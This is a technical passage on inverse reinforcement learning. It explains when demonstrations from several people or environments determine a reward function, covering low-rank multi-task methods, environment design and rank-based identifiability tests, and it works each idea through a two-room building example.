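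Gleave and Habryka's penalised method keeps a single reward estimate for each visitor instead of a distribution. In the two-room building, every run starts in the hall and leaves it at once, so the demonstrator and the learner's policy always spend the same time there. Step 2 of their algorithm therefore never changes the hall's reward. The penalty pulls each visitor's value towards the average, which stays where it started. If the starting values were random and averaged 0.3, the method would give every visitor a reward of 0.3 for the hall. A posterior over the hall's reward would still have the full spread of the prior.

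The single estimate also omits the uncertainty about each individual. In the earlier example of ten people, the one who went right had a 57 percent probability of preferring the left room. An estimated preference of 0.06 could describe either this person or someone the observer has watched for years and knows to be nearly indifferent.

In 2018, the reduced computation was a strong reason to accept these losses. That reason is weaker now that QVIRL can approximate a posterior in environments as large as video games, though QVIRL infers only one reward function at a time.

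### A few shared patterns of choice

The low-rank method of Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2026, also returns single estimates, but it is designed for large numbers of people. It assumes that everyone's choices combine the same few patterns in different proportions. Pick a reference action a₀ in each state. For person i, the log-odds of action a against the reference action are

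Θᵢ(s,a) = log πᵢ(a|s) − log πᵢ(a₀|s) = Wᵢ₁ φ₁(s,a) + … + Wᵢₖ φₖ(s,a)

Everyone shares the same k basis functions φ, and each person has their own k weights W. So a table of log-odds with a row for each person has rank at most k, which gives the method its name.

One of their test environments has 6,561 states and 11 actions, so each person's policy consists of 65,610 log-odds, or about 8.4 million for 128 people. With four basis functions, the observer needs only about 263,000 numbers.

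The assumption lets an observer predict a person's choices in places they have never been. Suppose the two-room building has a second hall, with doors to a garden and a cellar. Among visitors seen in both halls, the log-odds of choosing the garden are always twice the log-odds of choosing the left room, so one basis function is enough to describe all their preferences. Someone seen only in the first hall, who goes left 86 percent of the time, has log-odds of 1.8 there. The prediction for the second hall is 3.6, or a 97 percent chance of choosing the garden. If the two preferences were unrelated, the observer would need two basis functions, and choices in the first hall would not help predict choices in the second.

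The algorithm has two stages. In the first, it fits all the weights and basis functions together, by maximising the likelihood of everyone's actions minus a penalty on large values. In the second, it turns basis functions into rewards. As van der Laan and colleagues do, Tran and colleagues pick one reward function from each equivalence class by fixing each state's average reward under a reference policy μ. In their experiments μ chooses uniformly and the average is zero. For each basis function, the algorithm then solves

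vⱼ(s,a) = Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) Σ_b μ(b|s′) [γvⱼ(s′,b) − φⱼ(s′,b)]

and computes a basis reward Rⱼ by taking φⱼ − γvⱼ and subtracting its average under μ in each state. Person i's reward function is Wᵢ₁R₁ + … + WᵢₖRₖ. Regression on the recorded steps gives vⱼ, so this stage doesn't require a model of the transitions. The slow part of the work grows with the number of basis functions, and a new person adds only k weights to estimate.

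This shortcut is approximate because Tran and colleagues leave out a normalising term. The exact calculation starts from log πᵢ(a|s), which differs from Θᵢ(s,a) by that term. The term isn't a weighted sum of the basis functions, so including it would generally mean solving a separate problem for every person. Leaving it out makes no difference in the original two-room building, where nobody has a choice to make after the first step, but it can distort rewards when different actions lead to states with different normalising terms.

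They measured the effect in 12 comparisons. The exact method and the approximation each did better in five, and the other two were too close to call. The exact method took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the approximation with only five to eight people. Their theoretical guarantees cover the exact method, but their main experiments all use the approximation.

The experiments used three simulated domains, each with rewards built from four features that the learner could not see:

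- FourRooms, a 19-by-19 grid in which agents with a limited view collect coloured objects
- Highway, a driving task with continuously varying positions and speeds
- RecSim, a recommender system whose users tire of a topic after enough clicks

The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards for 128 people with 500 recorded decisions each. For each person, it covers only states that they never visited but someone else did.

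| Method | Highway | FourRooms | RecSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate fitting | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four clusters | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The advantage over separate fitting was largest in RecSim. Users there tend to stay with their favourite topics, so one person's record leaves large gaps that other people's records can fill. In FourRooms, even the low-rank estimate accounted for only about 28 percent of the variation in the true rewards. On Highway, with 100 decisions per person, separate fitting fell to −0.10, while the low-rank method still reached 0.84. Clustering did nearly as well with many people, at 0.82, but scored only 0.30 with eight.

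The low-rank method's computing time grew roughly as the number of people raised to the power 0.21. At that rate, going from 8 to 128 people would less than double the time, whereas separate fitting would take about 16 times as long. With 128 people, the low-rank method was about 13 times as fast as separate fitting on Highway, 6 times as fast on FourRooms and 4 times as fast on RecSim.

Tran and colleagues also tested the rewards after changing RecSim to show users less of their favourite topic. Policies planned from low-rank rewards kept their share of the best possible return even as users moved into unfamiliar states. When the rewards were fitted separately, that share fell by 17.6 percentage points for every extra 10 percentage points of time that users spent in those states. They did not run this test in the other two domains, where plausible changes to the environment did not push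 agents far enough into unfamiliar states.

Planning turns rewards into choices nonlinearly, so four reward features can produce more than four patterns of choices, and the low-rank assumption does not follow from having only four features. Because the assumption is about choices, an observer can check it by trying different values of k. In the experiments, too few basis functions reduced accuracy gradually, while extra ones did little harm.

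As with other kinds of pooling, the inferred rewards are most likely to be wrong for people with unusual needs. Suppose one of the 128 people uses a wheelchair and avoids every route with stairs. Combining the other people's patterns may not reproduce this, and adding a basis function for one person improves the total likelihood only slightly, so the fit may leave it out. Routes planned for that person from the inferred rewards could then include stairs. Real populations probably contain many such exceptions, and Tran and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real behaviour.

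## Whether more tasks or environments settle the reward

Suppose an observer has watched someone in the two-room building for years and still doesn't know how much that person likes the hall. Watching the same person in a different building can reveal the hall's reward directly, but watching other people in the same building can reveal it only if the observer adds assumptions about how people resemble one another.

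### The same person in another building

Adding a third action, stay, to the hall gives the demonstrator a choice that depends on the hall's reward. The table gives the Boltzmann probabilities, with β = 0.2, for the three reward functions that no amount of data from the original building could separate.

| r(hall), r(left), r(right) | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 50.0% | 41.8% | 8.3% |
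| 0, 0, −1 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 7.6% |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If the three are equally likely beforehand, a single move to the left brings the probability of (5, 1, 0) below 0.1 percent. Telling (0, 1, 0) from (0, 0, −1) at odds of 20 to 1 takes about 750 choices on average, because someone who likes the left room loses only 0.9 by waiting one step. Still, enough data from this building determine how the hall compares with both rooms.

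A constant added to every reward stays invisible, here and in any other building where the rewards continue forever.

The example also assumes that rewards depend only on states. If they can also depend on actions, the new action has its own unknown reward, and someone who stays in the hall may like the hall or may just dislike opening doors.

### With a free choice of environments

Amin and Singh worked out how much an observer could learn about a demonstrator's reward function by designing environments at will. They assumed that the demonstrator always acts optimally and that its rewards depend only on the state. Under these assumptions, two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

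Their procedure finds the rewards as follows:

1. Arrange the states in pairs, and let the demonstrator either remain in a state or move to its partner. The choice shows which state is better. Repeat with the winners to find the best state, and do the same with the losers to find the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between remaining there and a lottery that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The best and worst states are now absorbing.
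3. Adjust α by repeated halving, for all states at once, until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent.

If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, a demonstrator who is indifferent at α = 0.7 values the state at 0.3. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. About 21 are enough for 100 states and an error of 0.01.

Few real observers could arrange such lotteries, so Amin and Singh also tested a more limited experimenter who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Their greedy method picks the maze that, in the worst case, rules out the largest volume of reward functions. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any cell was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With only one maze, the lowest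 such error was above 5. However, the observer saw the demonstrator's entire policy in each maze, which is much more than a few recorded walks would provide.

### Two discount factors

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough to determine the reward if the demonstrator follows their entropy-regularised model, in which the frequency of mistakes gives information about the size of the rewards. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors or both.

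The heavy door from earlier shows why the discount factor matters. Let A be the immediate reward for taking the action left minus that for taking the action right, and let D be r(left) − r(right). The gap in Q* between the two actions is

A + [γ / (1 − γ)] D

With γ = 0.9 the gap is A + 9D, so a heavy right-hand door (A = 9, D = 0) and a preference for the left room (A = 0, D = 1) both give a gap of 9 and produce the same behavior. With γ = 0.5 the gap is A + D, so a demonstrator who prefers the left room goes left 55 percent of the time, while one avoiding the heavy door still goes left 86 percent of the time. Observing behavior under both discount factors, with the reward function unchanged, gives two equations for the two unknowns, A and D.

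The two discount factors need to be far apart. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the equations have a unique solution, they can magnify small errors in the estimated policies. In this example, an error of 1 in one of the gaps shifts the estimate of D by about 0.13 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1.1 if they are 0.9 and 0.89.

The observer must also know both discount factors and both values of β. Suppose two people dislike the heavy door equally and don't care which room they end up in, but the less patient one is also more careless, with β = 0.022. That person goes left 55 percent of the time. An observer who assumes β = 0.2 for both will conclude that they prefer the left room and don't mind the door. It seems hard to find two real people who have the same reward function and differ only in a discount factor that the observer knows. Changes to the environment are a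 more promising source of information.

### A test for any pair of environments

The general argument starts from Cao and colleagues' formula for a single environment, which gives the reward once the observer has chosen a value for each state. Two environments with the same reward function give two expressions for it, so

(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σₛ′ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σₛ′ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

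The observer knows everything here except the state values v₁ and v₂, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues' condition for determining the reward up to a constant is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent. The test extends to three or more demonstrators.

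In the two-room building, swapping the doors shows whether the demonstrator only dislikes one of the actions, since such a person would keep taking the other one. But the rank is 4, and the test requires 5. The hall's reward is still undetermined because the demonstrator leaves the hall at once in both versions of the building.

If only the discount factor differs, Rolland and colleagues have a simpler test. They subtract the transition table of every other action from that of one chosen action and stack the differences into a matrix, which must have rank n − 1. The same condition lets a single demonstrator reveal a state-only reward, so the original two-room building fails it (rank 1) and the building with a stay action meets it (rank 2). In that second building, demonstrations under two known discount factors determine the reward function up to a constant, even if rewards depend on actions.

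Most environments have more varied transitions than this building. Cao and colleagues generated one with 10 states and 5 actions and tried to recover its reward from six random starting points. The rewards fitted to one policy reproduced the behaviour but were wrong, while those fitted to two policies, for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25, were correct up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states, and every pair passed the test. Two 100-cell grids that differed only in how often the agent moved at random also passed.

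But no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. If the demonstrator enjoys rain, that adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is then unidentifiable even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. Their example is a model of a firm's investments in which productivity varies randomly. Identifiability required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), two environments determined it exactly.

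### Choosing the next environment

A Bayesian learner can combine environments without solving these equations. Given the reward function, demonstrations from different environments are independent, so their likelihoods multiply:

P(r|D₁, …, D_K) ∝ P(r) × P(D₁|r,T₁) × … × P(D_K|r,T_K)

Each factor uses the Q* of its own environment. Samplers such as PolicyWalk need only minor changes, but they must plan in every environment for each candidate reward function.

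Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this posterior to choose where the demonstrator should act next. For each available environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior and notes how large that loss still is. It then picks the environment where the loss is greatest:

max over T of min over π of E[V*(r,T) − V^π(r,T)]

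Suppose the three reward functions in the first table are equally likely. In the original building, and with the doors swapped, going to the left room is optimal under all three, so the expected loss is zero. In the building with a stay action, staying is optimal under the average reward function. Staying loses 9 if the true rewards are (0, 1, 0) and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 3. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration in that building. A building with every exit blocked would have no loss, so the learner avoids environments in which the demonstrator can do nothing useful.

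Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this in a maze with three goals and several patches of lava. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes that it chose itself, it had located every goal and most of the lava. With one fixed maze, it found only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator had no reason to walk further. Random mazes also left some goals undiscovered, and some of these mazes cut the demonstrator off from every goal. The paper shows these results as example maps, not as averages over many trials.

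For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with point estimates of the reward, one from each environment, computed by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They tested this approach in a continuous maze and on three simulated robots, with changes to the walls, the robots' bodies or gravity. Every method received 50 demonstrations. The table gives average returns in new environments, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

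| | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Rewards from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Rewards from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Seeing several environments helped with all three robots, but choosing them carefully made a clear difference only in the maze and for Swimmer. Random choice did better for Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the difference was within experimental error. Cloning did best for Swimmer because the copied movements happened to work under every change. In the maze, more demonstrations in a single environment brought no significant improvement, while the method that kept choosing new environments improved until about 25 demonstrations.

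### Many people in one building

Suppose a thousand people with different reward functions each walk through the original building many times. The transition probabilities and the discount factor determine which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. If everyone shares these, the same changes leave each person's likelihood unchanged.

The observer learns about the population through φ, the parameters of the shared prior. Writing C for an equivalence class, the probability of everyone's demonstrations is

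P(D₁, …, D_M|φ) = ∏ₘ ∫ P(Dₘ|C) P(C|φ) dC

Here φ affects the records only through P(C|φ), the share of the population in each class. If two populations have the same shares, each possible record is equally likely under both, even if everyone in one loves the hall and everyone in the other hates it. With enough people and data, the observer can learn how preferences between the rooms vary, but any conclusion about the hall has to come from the form of the hyperprior.

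Such conclusions can look like findings. Suppose the data show that r(left) − r(right) has mean 0 and variance 8 across the population. If the observer assumes that all three rewards vary independently and by the same amount, each must have a variance of 4. The observer then concludes that people's rewards for the hall have a standard deviation of 2, although no one's behaviour depended on them. If the observer allows correlation, the rooms' rewards could just as well have variances of 16 and a correlation of 0.75. If the hall's variance can also differ from the rooms', the data don't constrain it at all.

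The Dirichlet prior of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf goes further, because it makes each person's rewards non-negative and sum to one. Someone whose rewards for the two rooms differ by 0.9 must value the hall at 0.1 or less. If β is known, the distribution of these differences across a large population determines all three Dirichlet parameters, including the average reward of the hall. An observer could report this average very precisely even if nobody ever had the chance to stay in the hall. Checking the model's predictions in the same building would not expose an error in this average, because other hyperpriors with quite different averages can predict the same behaviour.

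The observer can learn about the hall by pooling data if some people use a building with a stay action. Their choices show how much people in general like the hall, and the observer can use the shared prior to apply this to someone seen only in the original building. But the people in the two buildings must be comparable. If those who like lingering in halls choose buildings that allow it, the observer will overestimate how much everyone else likes the hall.

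### What other people's records can supply

Another reason for not knowing a reward is that a particular person never visited the relevant state. Here pooling does help, as the low-rank method of Tran and colleagues showed. They also worked out when other people's records are enough. Let d(i,s) be the share of the data that comes from person i in state s, and let Δ be a possible error in the table of everyone's log-odds. Their coverage coefficient is

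c₀ = min over Δ of [Σ d(i,s) |Δ(i,s)|²] / [Σ |Δ(i,s)|²]

The minimum is taken over errors that the low-rank fit could plausibly make. If c₀ is zero, some such error lies entirely in places the data do not cover, so the data cannot correct it. If c₀ is positive, the error in the log-odds shrinks as data accumulate. Their bound on this error is proportional to 1/c₀, so with large samples, halving c₀ means the observer needs about four times as much data for the same guarantee.

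Tran and colleagues give an example with two people, two states and two actions. Person 2 never visits state 2, and one shared pattern explains everyone's choices. Person 1 has log-odds of θ in state 1 and zero in state 2, and person 2 has log-odds of zero in state 1. Let x be the missing entry:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | θ | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | x |

A table with one pattern has rank one, so θ × x must equal 0 × 0. If θ is not zero, x must therefore be zero, and the observer learns how person 2 would choose in a state that person 2 never entered. But if person 1 had been indifferent in state 1 and had a preference in state 2, any value of x would fit, because the choices in state 1 would not show how strongly person 2 shares that preference.

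However many visits are observed, the visitors to each state must therefore differ enough, as a group, to reveal all the shared patterns, and each person must visit states where those patterns show. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted observations of the people who revealed most about one pattern in selected states. They deleted equally many observations from matched states without regard to the pattern, and none from a third set. The error in the targeted pattern rose steadily as they deleted more, and the extra error over the matched states was concentrated in that pattern.

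More data from each person did not always make up for missing coverage either. Tran and colleagues varied the record from 100 to 10,000 decisions per person, and the low-rank method was the most accurate on unvisited states at every record length. Separate fitting came close only on Highway with 10,000 decisions. In FourRooms and RecSim, people's habits left some states unvisited even in the longer records.

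Everything above concerns choices. To turn choices into rewards, Tran and colleagues fix each state's average reward, which adds the assumption that this average is the same for everyone.

In the two-room building, suppose that average is zero and the reference policy chooses evenly between the actions. An absorbing room offers no real choice, so its reward must be zero for everyone. Someone who goes left 86 percent of the time with β = 0.2 then gets a reward of 4.5 for going left and −4.5 for going right. Library and café visitors would appear to differ only in which action they enjoy, so these rewards would mispredict their choices if the builder swapped the doors.

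Tran and colleagues applied the same normalisation to the true rewards before comparing them, so their accuracy figures cannot show whether the assumption holds. They leave relaxing the assumption to future work.

### What a new environment requires

A learner often doesn't need the full reward function to find the optimal policy in a new environment. If nobody can stay in the new building's hall, it doesn't matter how pleasant the hall is. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards inferred from two environments are guaranteed to give the optimal policy in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In their rank test, this means that adding the third environment raises the rank by exactly n, the number of unknown state values it introduces.

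Suppose the observer has seen the two-room building with the doors both ways round, which gives a rank of 4. In a new building, the left door leads to the right room 30 percent of the time. The rank rises by three, to 7, so every compatible reward function gives the correct policy. If the left door instead jams 30 percent of the time and leaves the agent in the hall, the rank rises by four, to 8. The hall's reward now affects the choice, and some compatible reward functions give the wrong policy.

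Rolland and colleagues found that inferred rewards could be useful in new environments even when the true reward could not be fully identified. In a grid with random wind, demonstrations under four wind patterns were enough to find the optimal policy under a new pattern, although the inferred rewards were wrong. In the investment model, two environments with productivity shocks of standard deviation 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to find the optimal policy for a third with 0.6. The part of the reward that remained unknown there was one that no policy could affect.

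A Bayesian learner can run a similar check with the posterior. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the expected loss of the best policy is zero in every available environment, the posterior mean gives an optimal policy in all of them. This guarantee is weaker than the rank condition's because it covers only reward functions with nonzero posterior probability. A narrow prior can make the expected loss small by excluding the possibility that the person loves the hall.

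The rank condition depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, not on the number of people. An observer who knows the new environment can therefore check the condition before collecting any demonstrations.
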